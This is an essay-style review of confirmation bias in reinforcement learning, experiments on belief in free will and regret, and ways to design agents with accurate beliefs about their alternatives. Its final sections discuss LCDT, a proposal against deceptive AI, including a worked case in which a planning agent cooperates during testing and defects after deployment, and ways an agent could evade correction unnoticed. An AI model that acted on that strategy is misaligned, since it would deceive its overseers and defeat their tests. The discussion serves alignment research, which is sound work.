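In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues ran two experiments with 20 adults each. On every trial, a participant chose between two symbols, each of which could win or lose a point. Each session had four pairs of symbols, and each pair came up 24 times. In one pair, both symbols won half the time. In two pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last pair, the figures were 83% and 17%, but they swapped after 12 trials. Each participant completed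 two sessions, making 192 choices in total.

In the first experiment, participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and they learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. In the second, participants saw the results of both symbols, and they learned more from bad surprises about the symbol they hadn't chosen. This suggests that they learned more from news that supported their choice, rather than from good news in general. A model with two learning rates, one for news that favoured the choice and one for news against it, fitted their behaviour better than a model with four separate rates.

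One can measure the bias as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum, so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give a bias of 0.5. Palminteri and colleagues split the participants in the second experiment into a more biased half, who averaged 0.72, and a less biased half, who averaged 0.36. The two halves did equally well with the pairs that never changed, but the more biased half picked the better symbol less often after the swap. Strong bias therefore had a disadvantage and no benefit in this experiment. But even the less biased half had a substantial bias, so the comparison doesn't show how someone without any would have done.

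In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues ran four further experiments, with 98 people in all, to test whether the bias depends on making the choice oneself. Participants chose freely on some trials and had to accept a choice made for them on others. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports that the bias appeared only with free choices. It was about the same whether rewards were common or rare, and whether people chose by pressing a key or by not pressing one. When the choice was forced, people weighed good and bad results equally but learned more slowly, according to Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make*. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* also found higher learning rates for free choices than for instructed ones.

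To learn in this way, an agent has to distinguish its own choices from someone else's. It can do that without believing that it could have done otherwise. A deterministic program can correctly record that its own comparison picked one option and an instruction picked another. The experiments varied who made the choice but not whether people thought they could have chosen differently.

### How a false value can raise earnings

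In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners who repeatedly chose between two options and saw the rewards from both. Each option gave a reward of 1 or nothing, and the simulations covered 45 pairs of reward probabilities between 5% and 95%. They mainly compared these learners with one that averaged all the rewards it had seen from each option, which is the best method if the probabilities stay the same and the learner always picks the option it rates higher.

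The simulated learners didn't always do that. Their choices were noisy, and they picked option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>)/β</sup>),

where β measures the noise. If β is close to zero, they nearly always pick the option with the higher value, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random. Over 1,024 trials, the results were as follows.

| Noise β | Best rates for the biased learner | Its earnings compared with the averaging learner's |
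|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 and 0.05 | about 0.2% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.15 and 0.05 | 1.6% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.30 and 0.05 | 4.6% higher |
| 0.3 | 0.35 and 0.05 | 5.5% higher |

Suppose one option pays 65% of the time and the other 35%. A learner with accurate values sees a gap of 0.3. If β is 0.3, she picks the better option about 73% of the time and earns 0.57 per trial. A biased learner might value the options at 0.8 and 0.2. Her gap is 0.6, so she picks the better option about 88% of the time and earns 0.61. Both of her values are wrong, but they are in the right order, and the wider gap makes noise less likely to reverse her choice.

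This is another case of one error offsetting another, but here the biased learner does better than one with an accurate belief. The percentages somewhat favor the bias, because Lefebvre and colleagues used whichever rates earned the most at each noise level, and a real learner wouldn't know those rates in advance.

The bias also speeds up decisions. In a version of the simulation that included decision time, a wider gap led to faster choices, both right and wrong. Even a severe bias then increased earnings per unit of time, although Lefebvre and colleagues warn that this may hold only where mistakes have minor consequences.

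### Getting stuck with the worse option

The wider gap helps only if the learner favours the better option. Suppose the options pay 60% and 40% of the time, and a learner with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 always picks the one she rates higher. By Lefebvre and colleagues' formulas, her values for the two options tend to hover around one of two pairs.

| | True average payoff | Her value if she favours the better option | Her value if she favours the worse option |
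|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Worse option | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

A little bad luck at the start can put her in the last column. If she begins with both values at 0.5 and tries the worse option first, there is a 16% chance that it gives a reward and the better one doesn't. Her values are then 0.65 for the worse option and 0.35 for the better one, almost exactly where a mistaken learner settles. With learning rates as high as these, her values change a lot from trial to trial and she may soon escape. With much lower rates in a similar ratio, she can go on favouring the worse option for a long time. One simulated learner did so for about 500 trials.

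A learner can get stuck like this only if her bias is strong enough. If the better option pays with probability p and the worse one with probability q, the ratio of her two rates must be above

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

This ratio is 1.5 for options that give a reward 60% and 40% of the time, 3 for 75% and 25%, and 9 for 90% and 10%. Lefebvre and colleagues cite a study in which people's learning rates averaged about 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3. Someone with that ratio is mainly at risk when the options are fairly similar, and picking the wrong one then loses the least reward.

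Stronger biases make earnings more variable. With options that paid 65% and 35% of the time, simulated learners with learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15 chose better on average than unbiased ones. Learners with rates of 0.45 and 0.05 did worse, because some of them got stuck. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the case for a moderate bias from individuals to groups.

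A false expectation can be even harder to correct if it affects what people perceive. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* considers people who see a meaningless cue before a painful stimulus. If a cue that suggests high pain makes the stimulus hurt more, and people also learn more from results that match the cue, their expectations may never approach the truth and may even move further from it.

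### When payoffs change or stay hidden

Biased learners discount evidence that the better option has become the worse one, which could lower their earnings. In the simulations, whether it did depended on the noise. With β at 0.3, biased learners still earned more than unbiased ones when the probabilities swapped once, swapped three times or drifted gradually. Without noise, no biased learner did significantly better than the best unbiased one, and a ratio of 3 lowered earnings. Lefebvre and colleagues speculate that a strong bias suited our ancestors, who often had to make quick and therefore noisy decisions, better than it suits people with time to think.

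The benefit is also less reliable if the learner sees only the outcome of the option she chose. She can still learn three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones about that option, but she can't apply the reversed rates to the other option because she doesn't see its outcome.

- If they pay 10% and 20% of the time, her values settle near 0.25 and 0.43, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.18.
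- If they pay 80% and 90% of the time, her values settle near 0.92 and 0.96, so the gap shrinks to 0.04.

In the second case, both values are close to the maximum of 1, and she would do better to learn more from bad news. People don't seem to make this adjustment. Palminteri told Scientific American that the bias "seems to be hardwired". But it may not be entirely fixed, since Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran found in *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (2025) that the reliability of feedback can shape biases in learning from rewards.

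### Bias or habit

The experimenters infer people's learning rates from their choices, but someone who keeps choosing a symbol after it loses may have learned too little from the loss, or may just tend to repeat her choices. If the experimenters use a model that includes only the first possibility, they will mistake any such habit for a bias in learning.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, reanalysed Palminteri and colleagues' data with a model that also allowed for a gradually strengthening habit. The bias disappeared in the experiment that showed only the chosen symbol's result. Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covers nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Allowing for habit made the estimated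 bias smaller, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and when all nine were combined.

That reply assumed the combined model can be used to distinguish a bias from a habit. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested this by simulating people who had a habit but learned equally from all news. Fitting the combined model to their choices often showed a bias anyway. Even with the better of two fitting methods, this false bias disappeared in one common task only after about 7,000 trials per person, and most of these experiments have a few hundred.

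They then checked whether the bias in ten published experiments was larger than habit alone would produce. It was larger in five of them when they measured the bias as the difference between the two rates, and in four when they also divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Pooling all ten, they still found a bias on both measures.

People saw both payoffs in only three of the ten experiments. Palminteri and colleagues' second experiment, with 20 participants, passed both measures. One of Chambon's, with 24, passed only the first. Sugawara and Katahira's, the largest with 143, failed both. So people probably are biased in how they learn from their own choices, but the evidence that they undervalue an option whose payoffs they can see is weaker than the early results suggested.

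Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that would separate the two explanations more cleanly. It has two good options with the same average payoff, one more variable than the other, and two poor options that differ in the same way. People first learn about the options by choosing between a good one and a poor one, seeing both payoffs each time. Then they choose between the two good options, and between the two poor ones. A biased learner should prefer the more variable good option, because she has given extra weight to its highest payoffs. She should also prefer the less variable poor option, because she has given extra weight to the lowest payoffs of the more variable one. A habit wouldn't produce this pattern, and neither would a taste for risk, which would favour the more variable option both times. The paper tests the idea only on simulated learners.

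### Accurate values with steadier choices

A learner with accurate values could get the same protection from noise by choosing more steadily. The formula for noisy choice depends only on the gap divided by β, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the noise. The accurate learner in the earlier example picked the better option 73% of the time. If her β fell from 0.3 to 0.15, she would pick it 88% of the time, as the biased learner does. Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an unbiased learner with less noise could do equally well.

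The accurate learner may not need to reduce the noise. If it enters only at the moment of choice, she can store the true values of 0.65 and 0.35 and double the difference between them when she decides, without believing the doubled figure. Her values also stay accurate if she has bad luck early on, so she avoids the biased learner's risk of settling on the worse option. If she could multiply the difference by a large enough number, her choices would be almost free of noise, and in the simulations without noise the accurate learner earned slightly more than the biased one.

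Multiplying the difference between the values a learner compares wouldn't help if those values were already noisy, because it would multiply the noise too. People may also be unable to make their choices much steadier. Lefebvre and colleagues point to evidence that people choose inconsistently even when they can see both payoffs and have nothing to gain from experimenting. An inflated value could help someone like that.

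A habit of repeating choices might also help her. Lefebvre and colleagues note that other mechanisms for sticking with a choice might raise earnings too, though they did not compare them. If her early choices were mostly good, a habit would make a random slip less likely. Like the bias, it would make her slower to adapt when the payoffs changed, but she could still keep an accurate estimate of what the other symbol pays.

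## Experiments on belief in free will and on regret

People in the experiments with symbols could learn in a biased way without having any opinion about free will. Other psychologists have tried to change people's beliefs about free will directly. They usually have people read that free will is an illusion, and then observe how they behave.

### Two experiments on cheating

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported the first experiments of this kind. In one, 30 undergraduates each read a passage from a book by the scientist Francis Crick. Some read a passage claiming that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the others read one that didn't mention free will. They then filled in a questionnaire about free will and did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault in the program, the answer to each sum would appear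 on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. In fact, the computer kept count. Students who had read the passage against free will let an average of 14.0 answers appear, compared with 9.7 for the others.

That is a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of a short passage. Vohs and Schooler report a t statistic of 3.04, which compares the difference with the variation expected by chance. If the two groups were the same size, however, the published averages and standard deviations give a t of about 2.4. The evidence would then be somewhat weaker than the reported t statistic suggests, though the difference would still be statistically significant. The experiment also counted students who did nothing as cheating, so the passage may have made people passive rather than dishonest.

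Vohs and Schooler raised that problem themselves, and in their second experiment students had to do something in order to cheat. The usable data came from 119 students in five conditions. In three conditions, students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which were for free will, against it, or about unrelated facts, depending on the condition. They then worked on 15 exam problems, marked their own answers, shredded their answer sheets and took $1 for each problem they claimed to have solved. In the other two conditions, the experimenter marked the answers, which showed how many problems students really solved. Students who had read the statements against free will and paid themselves took the most money. Those who had read the statements for free will reported a stronger belief in it than those who had read unrelated facts, but took about the same amount.

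Because of the shredder, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each group of two to five students had taken in total. The published analysis counts each student as a separate observation, although the members of a group shared a single average. A manuscript by Vohs and Schooler with corrected statistics has 72 observations, about as many as counting each group once would give. In the corrected analysis, the differences among the five conditions fall just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.068), but a comparison of the suspected cheats with everyone else still meets it (p = 0.01).

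The students who cheated also went home with more money. If the result is real, doubting free will was profitable in this experiment, and believing in it benefited whoever supplied the money. This would fit Smilansky's defence of the illusion, which concerns what society needs, but it is no evidence that the belief improves its holder's own results.

### Attempts to repeat the results

A large collaborative project on the reproducibility of psychology tested the effect on cheating and did not find it, according to *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior*. In 2020, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues reported five more studies, four of them preregistered, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* The studies had 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982 participants. The researchers found it harder to reliably lower people's belief in free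 will than earlier work had implied, and they found little evidence linking that belief to cheating.

A text that doesn't change people's beliefs is unlikely to change their behavior, but in another failed replication the text did weaken belief in free will. People usually slow down just after making a mistake in a reaction-time test, and an earlier experiment had found that they slowed down less after reading Crick. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* describes a repeat of that experiment with the same test. The passage weakened belief in free will by 0.20 to 0.33 standard deviations, depending on the questionnaire scale, compared with 0.22 in the original, but it had no detectable effect on how much people slowed down.

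In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The unpublished experiments matter because journals are more likely to publish results that support a striking idea than results that don't. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people scored higher after material against free will.

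| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average effect | Published only | Unpublished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.23 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

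The material changes people's beliefs only slightly, and the change seems to fade quickly. It averaged 0.38 standard deviations when researchers asked about free will straight away, and 0.21 when they asked after another task. The original cheating experiment looks unusual here too, because Crick's passage lowered its readers' belief in free will by about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.17 across 48 experiments that used the passage.

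The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. The smallest experiments tended to find the largest effects, as you would expect if small experiments get published mainly when they happen to succeed. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this pattern, their estimates for all four kinds of behaviour fell to zero. They warn that there are too few experiments on cheating, conformity and punishment for the corrections to be reliable. They also looked at how the p-values of 49 significant results were distributed, since real effects produce more very low p-values than ones just under 0.05. The distribution was nearly flat, and without the strongest result it gave no evidence that any of the effects were real. But the test didn't show that there were no effects either.

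The material may change behaviour only when it changes belief, but the evidence for this is weak. For antisocial behaviour there is no sign of it, since the average effect was 0.30 in the experiments that confirmed a change in belief and 0.37 in the rest. For cheating, the averages were 0.94 and 0.02, which is more promising, but three of the four results behind the 0.94 come from Vohs and Schooler's paper.

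The later studies could still have missed a modest effect. In Vohs and Schooler's data, the correlation between belief in free will and cheating was about −0.5. If belief influences cheating that strongly, lowering belief by 0.29 standard deviations would raise cheating by about 0.15 standard deviations. Having an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 750 people in each of two groups. The later work therefore doesn't show that belief in free will has no influence on honesty, but it makes an effect of 0.9, found in 30 students, very hard to believe.

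### What the readings change

All these experiments manipulated belief in a general thesis about free will. Nobody told the students that they were unable to press the space bar. A student could agree with Crick and still think, "I could have pressed it," meaning she would have pressed it if she had wanted to.

It is also unclear what people give up when they report less belief in free will. According to Genschow and colleagues, most people who believe in it mean that they control their behaviour and are responsible for it, and many don't think determinism would take that away. A participant who never believed that her choices were free from prior causes can't have lost that belief by reading the passage. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) systematically reviews what ordinary people mean by the term.

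The passage can also affect other attitudes. *Relating free will beliefs and attitudes* points out that Crick compares belief in free will to belief in a flat Earth, so his readers may come to think badly of the idea as well as doubt it. Genschow and colleagues found that material against free will also reduced belief in *dualism*, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by 0.29, which was as large as the average drop in belief in free will. That could matter for behaviour, since a follow-up to an earlier study of helping is titled *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*.

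*'Irresponsible and a Disservice'* makes the more damaging criticism that these experiments taught people fatalism. Vohs and Schooler suggested that their participants might have stopped resisting temptation because they thought, "why bother?" But determinism doesn't imply that effort is pointless. In Drescher's example, the agent gets to eat because it walks towards the fruit. Genschow and colleagues found a small rise of 0.13 in belief in fate. If people behaved worse because they had become fatalistic, the harm came from acquiring a false belief, and the experiments wouldn't show whether losing one does harm.

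### Belief in free will and imagined alternatives

Studies of how people think about their past choices are more relevant to whether the belief helps them learn than studies of cheating. In *The Making of Might-Have-Beens* (2015), Alquist, Ainsworth and colleagues tested whether people who believe more strongly in free will think more about how things could have gone differently. They changed people's belief in some studies and only measured it in others. In both, a stronger belief went with more counterfactual thinking, including about events in people's own lives.

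Alquist and colleagues start from the idea that thoughts about what might have been assume that one situation could have had several outcomes. But a man who misses his train can think, "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught it," without assuming this. Still, people who doubt free will may be less inclined to ask themselves what would have happened. If so, belief in free will could be useful as a prompt for such thoughts.

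However, people who think of more alternatives don't necessarily learn more. The man might think of five ways he could have caught the train and be wrong about the traffic in all of them. As Di Tillio and colleagues noted, filling in an imagined result helps only if the assumptions behind it are good. A fair test would check whether the people who thought of more alternatives later made better choices. Genschow and colleagues list two 2010 experiments by Stillman and Baumeister that found a significant effect on learning. But these are published results from the same period as the others, using the same kind of manipulation, and they don't deserve much weight until someone has repeated them with large samples.

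Alquist and colleagues again manipulated belief in a general thesis. They didn't change whether participants believed they could have acted otherwise on the occasion they were thinking about.

### Regret as a way of enforcing norms

Frith and Metzinger (2016), in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, discuss beliefs about particular occasions. They divide the sense of controlling an action into two parts, "I am doing this" and "I could have done something else," and they think regret depends on the second. Suppose Martin presents a colleague's idea as his own and later regrets it. On their account, he thinks that he should have given her the credit and that he could have.

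They are also unusually specific about what this "could have" means. They write that when someone feels regret, his brain represents him as having had several futures open to him, all consistent with exactly the same past. This is the strong belief in alternatives, which is false if determinism is true.

Frith and Metzinger think the belief has a social use. Adults reward and punish a child as though he could have behaved differently, so he grows up expecting others to hold him responsible. He also makes his group's wishes part of his model of himself. If he then acts against the group, he suffers for it even if nobody catches him, in effect punishing himself on the group's behalf. Later he avoids acts he expects to regret.

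Some steps in this account have experimental support. Frith and Metzinger cite evidence that people consider expected regret when they choose. They also cite an experiment in which people punished others who seemed to have deliberately failed to share, but not those who had followed the experimenter's instructions. This shows that people care whether someone else had a choice. For the claim that doubting free will makes a person's own behaviour worse, Frith and Metzinger rely on Vohs and Schooler, similar experiments, and the finding about slowing down after mistakes. Later researchers had trouble repeating these results.

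The experiments on conformity are also a problem for their proposal. If the sense of having had a choice helps to bring people into line with their group, weakening it should make them conform less, but in the published experiments people conformed more. The average effect across all six experiments is too uncertain to be strong evidence, and agreeing with other people's opinions is different from following a norm against one's own interests. Still, these results don't support the proposal.

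Regret may also be possible without the strong belief. Martin could think, "I took the credit because I was vain. If I had cared more about her, I would have behaved better, and I don't want to be like that." All of this could be true under determinism, and it might well hurt enough to change what he does next time. But believing that he could not have done otherwise might give him an excuse to stop thinking about it. Experiments could show how much the pain of regret depends on the strong belief, but none of the published experiments that Genschow and colleagues list has regret as its outcome.

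Even if the belief does strengthen regret, stronger regret isn't always better for the person who feels it. Frith and Metzinger mention that regret has been linked to anxiety, depression and insomnia. They also mention the Mopan Maya of Central America, who punish offenders according to the damage done rather than their intentions. This suggests that a society can enforce its norms without closely examining what an offender could have done instead, though nobody knows whether Mopan people experience their own actions differently.

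### Patients who do not report regret

In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), Camille and colleagues compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Each person repeatedly chose between two gambles and rated how they felt about the result. In some rounds they saw only what their own gamble paid, and in others they also saw what the other gamble would have paid.

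Healthy people judged their results by comparing them with those of the other gamble. Winning 50, for example, is less pleasant for someone who can see that the other gamble would have paid 200. They also learned to make choices they expected to regret less. The patients were happy when they won and unhappy when they lost, but they didn't report regret when the other gamble did better and didn't learn to avoid it.

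Coricelli and colleagues used a similar task in *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), but scanned the brains of healthy volunteers instead of testing patients. Activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose with regret. The volunteers became more averse to regret as the experiment went on, and the same pattern of activity appeared again just before they chose.

In both studies, the experimenters controlled whether people saw the result of the other gamble. The patients' damage caused them to differ emotionally from healthy people. The experimenters didn't try to change what the patients believed about their alternatives, and the patients presumably knew that they could have picked the other gamble. If so, believing that one could have chosen differently isn't enough to make someone feel regret or learn from it.

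Five patients are too few to conclude that people can't learn from missed payoffs without the emotion. The damage may also have made it harder for them to compare the two results. A program that uses regret matching learns from the same comparison without emotion, by subtracting one payoff from the other. People's brains may use emotion to make the comparison affect later choices. The regret in these gambles also rested on a true belief, since the screen showed what the other gamble would have paid.

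### How to test whether falsehood matters

An experiment on free will can compare people who believe in it with people who doubt it, but it can't compare a false belief in it with a true one, because the truth about free will is the same for both groups. Whether Crick's readers moved closer to the truth or further from it depends on whether he is right, and the experimenter would see the same behaviour in either case. Vohs and Schooler say that their results don't bear on whether free will exists.

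To vary whether the belief is true, an experimenter would need to study a narrower belief. Suppose people play one round of a game, pressing one of two buttons to open one of two boxes. For half of them, both buttons work. For the other half, the program disconnects one button at random before they choose. Anyone who presses the disconnected button leaves the experiment. The rest of that half opened a box but could not have opened the other one, because its button didn't work. Everyone who remains sees what was in both boxes, so they all know equally well what they missed. The experimenter then tells some players that the other box was available and others that it wasn't.

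| | Told that the other box was available | Told that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Both buttons worked | True belief in alternatives | False belief that there was none |
| Program disconnected the other button | False belief in alternatives | True belief that there was none |

Afterwards, everyone plays for money, knowing that their buttons work. The experimenter records how much regret players feel, how hard they try and how much they earn.

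The bottom row compares players who falsely believe they had alternatives with players in the same situation whose belief is accurate. If the players with the false belief went on to earn more, that belief would have been more useful than the accurate one. The left-hand column would show whether the same belief is just as useful when it is true. It should be, because the players in that column have heard and seen the same things. Being wrong would matter only if the players later faced something that depended on the truth. For example, the program might disconnect a button again, and the players might pay for advice about a box they couldn't open.

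A third group of players with a disconnected button would make the test more informative. The experimenter would tell them the truth, then ask them to suppose the button had worked and write down what they would choose next time. If they earned as much as the players with the false belief, the false belief would have given no benefit that supposing couldn't give. If they knew exactly what they had missed but still tried less hard and earned less, that would be the best evidence so far that people can gain from wrongly believing they could have done otherwise.

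## Designing agents with accurate beliefs about their alternatives

An experimenter can ask a player to suppose that a disconnected button worked, but she can't be sure he won't come to believe it. A program's designer has more control because she decides what the program stores and which of its parts read each entry. She can therefore work out how a false belief helped its holder and try to get the same benefit from something true.

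| What the false belief did | Accurate replacement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Led the agent to consider acts it would not take | Simulations labelled as suppositions | Time, and care with the labels |
| Kept the agent's knowledge of its habits from distorting its estimates | A causal model that ignores why the agent acts | Poor results if others predict the agent |
| Deterred rivals | A binding commitment | The price of binding, and carrying out the threat |
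| Protected a noisy chooser from slips | Accurate values, compared several times | More computation |
| Made up for a weak will | Full weight on later rewards | Little for a program, a lot for a person |

An agent needs to label its simulations so that it doesn't mistake them for real experience. Suppose a delivery robot has made ten real trips by lift and arrived on time in six of them. It then simulates 90 more trips in a model of the building where the lift never breaks down, and arrives on time in all 90. If it counts all 100 trips together, it will conclude that it arrives on time 96% of the time.

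A real commitment can replace a bluff, as the baker's contract did by making his threat of a price war true. With the earlier figures, the contract is worth up to 1.85 a year to an honest baker. A program might commit itself by letting its rivals read its code, provided they can check that it is running that code. Unlike a bluffer, the program then has to carry out its threat if someone ignores it.

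Equal learning rates would correct the biased learner's values but leave her choices noisy. To offset the noise, she could compare her corrected values five times and choose the option that wins most often. If the noise is independent each time, she would pick the better option about 88% of the time in the earlier example, as often as she did with biased values. Unlike doubling the gap, this works even if the noise arises when she reads the values, but it takes five comparisons instead of one.

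Confidence is harder to replace for someone like the lawyer, if expecting to win improves his performance. But a designer has little reason to build a program that does worse when it expects to lose.

### An agent with two stores

Consider again the program that always takes a $10 bill over a $5 bill. Its designer could give it two separate stores:

- **What I will do:** "I take the $10, with probability 1."
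- **What each act would bring:** "Taking the $5 would bring $5. Taking the $10 would bring $10."

The program starts with a list of the commands it can send to its arm. Being on the list means only that the program should evaluate the command. The program calculates how much money each command would bring in if the arm carried it out, writes the results in the second store, and sends the command with the larger result. The part that chooses never reads the first store, so a prediction there of which bill the program will take doesn't affect the choice, even if the prediction is correct and years old. Other parts read the first store, for example to tell the owner how much money to expect.

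Afterwards the program writes to its memory, "I took the $10, and my code and surroundings allowed nothing else. Taking the $5 would have given me $5." Both sentences are true. The program has everything it needs to choose and to review its choice, without recording that taking the $5 was physically possible.

The two stores could be parts of a single model, as long as the program knows which part to leave out when it evaluates an act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard way of doing this, which Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, apply to an agent's own acts. Their model of a single choice has a hidden state s, which may include facts about the agent that it can't observe, an act a and an outcome e:

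P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

The factor P(a | s) describes how the agent's make-up and circumstances lead to its act, so it belongs in the first store. Pearl's *intervention*, written do(a), deletes that factor and sets the act by hand. The probability of an outcome is then

P(e | do(a)) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The evidential rule has P(s | a) in place of P(s), because it treats the act as evidence about the hidden state.

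The difference matters for the robot described earlier, which goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it. Suppose one robot in a thousand is damaged this way. The left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10, but a damaged robot loses 100 whichever way it goes. So far, every intact robot has gone left and every damaged one has gone right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the act as evidence | 5 | −100 |
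| Using Pearl's intervention | 4.9 | 9.9 |

A robot that treats its act as evidence goes left forever. An intact robot that treats its act as an intervention, in Pearl's sense, goes right and earns 10. Its designer then has to update the first store, because intact robots now go right, but the second store stays the same.

The edited model is false as a description of the robot, because it leaves out the influence of the robot's make-up on its act. But the robot uses the model only to evaluate acts, and its first store still records that influence, so the edit is a supposition in this report's terms.

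Everitt and colleagues build a small falsehood into their framework. They require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, so that the agent can condition on any of them, but they also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic. They acknowledge the mismatch. For a single choice, the two-store agent doesn't need this falsehood, because the formula for do(a) doesn't contain the probability of the act. The agent only needs P(e | s, a) to come from knowledge of how the world works, such as the fact that a $5 bill is worth $5, rather than from a record of what happened when it took the $5.

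The intervention's main weakness is that it doesn't account for predictions of the agent's behavior, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are common, since employers try to predict whether staff are trustworthy and a predictor may be able to read an AI system's source code. With the usual amounts of money in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A designer who expects the agent to face predictors can have it evaluate habits instead of single acts, as policy regret does, but the agent then needs to know how others respond to its habits.

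*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, an online post, describes a test that suits a two-store agent. The agent receives an accurate forecast of its own behaviour and an observation about its situation, and must state what each act would probably bring. The act it rates highest is usually carried out, but occasionally a different one is carried out as an experiment. If the observation reveals whether the round is experimental, some acts have a probability of zero and the agent can no longer evaluate them by conditioning. The test scores the agent on its payoff and on how accurately it forecast the result of the act carried out, but its forecasts for the other acts are not graded directly. An agent that wrote "the $10 would bring nothing" and took the $5 would be perfectly accurate about the $5, and only its low payoff would reveal the problem.

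### Leaving out the influence on other agents

In the robot's case, the designer cuts the link that leads into the act. A 2021 proposal, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, instead cuts links that lead out of the act. An agent that follows LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") chooses as though its actions could not influence other agents' decisions or its own future ones.

The proposal was meant to prevent deception. An AI system might behave well in training only to get deployed, and then behave differently afterwards. To plan this, it has to consider how its behaviour will affect the people watching, which an LCDT agent leaves out of its calculation.

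It begins with an ordinary causal model in which someone has marked the decisions that belong to agents. On every path from its present act to another agent's decision, it cuts the last link. It still needs some prediction of what the other agent will do, so it averages over a fixed guess G about its own act:

P′(h) = Σ<sub>a</sub> G(a) · P(h | a),

where h is the other agent's decision. Suppose a person will open a door with probability 0.9 if the LCDT agent asks and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the fixed guess is that it asks half the time. Then P′(open) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whether or not it asks. It sees no point in asking. The proposal admits this cost, and suggests using such agents mainly to simulate other systems.

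In one of the proposal's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in a test or already deployed. In the test, defecting earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating persuades the overseer to deploy the agent. After deployment, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. If there is one test and the agent defects with probability p each time, it averages p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 5/8. So an agent that plans ahead will sometimes pass the test and defect later. The cut is meant to prevent this by making the LCDT agent believe that its behaviour in the test doesn't affect the overseer. Its choice then seems to it to matter only after deployment, where defecting is better, so it always defects and the overseer catches it in the test.

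The LCDT agent earns 1, while the best planner averages about 1.56. The false model makes the agent worse off by its own standard but benefits the people testing it.

The agent also probably does not believe the model. Under the proposal, it makes the cuts only when it decides, so it can keep an accurate model for learning. Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, similarly describes an LCDT agent as copying its best model of the world, making the copy deliberately wrong, finding the best plan in the copy, and carrying out that plan in the real world. This is another agent with two stores, one of which is deliberately false.

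Joe Collman raised the most detailed objections in the comments. Suppose an LCDT agent could burn the kite someone is flying. The person would otherwise move the kite left or right, but once it burns he can only wave his arms angrily. The agent has to predict that burning the kite won't affect what the person does, so it may be nearly certain that the kite is gone yet still expect him to fly it. Holtman thinks the agent could still calculate with such a model and would predict a man miming with a rope attached to nothing. He agrees that bad models can lead to bad decisions. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts the incoherence because it appears only when the agent decides and doesn't affect what it learns.

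Collman also pointed out that the agent can change the effect of a person's decision without influencing the decision itself. If it expects her to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. It would have no reason to hide this, so her colleagues might notice and correct it in training. But Collman worries that repeated correction would leave only the tricks that nobody notices.

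A more basic difficulty is that someone or something must mark which parts of the model are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of nerve cells and marks no single part as an agent, the links stay in place and the LCDT agent can plan to deceive her. Marking too many parts as agents also causes problems. The proposal mainly uses LCDT to imitate an idealised group of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves. Collman argued that an accurate simulation of such a group would itself contain agents, so the LCDT agent would ignore some effects of its adjustments to the simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern.

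### When the agent can inspect itself

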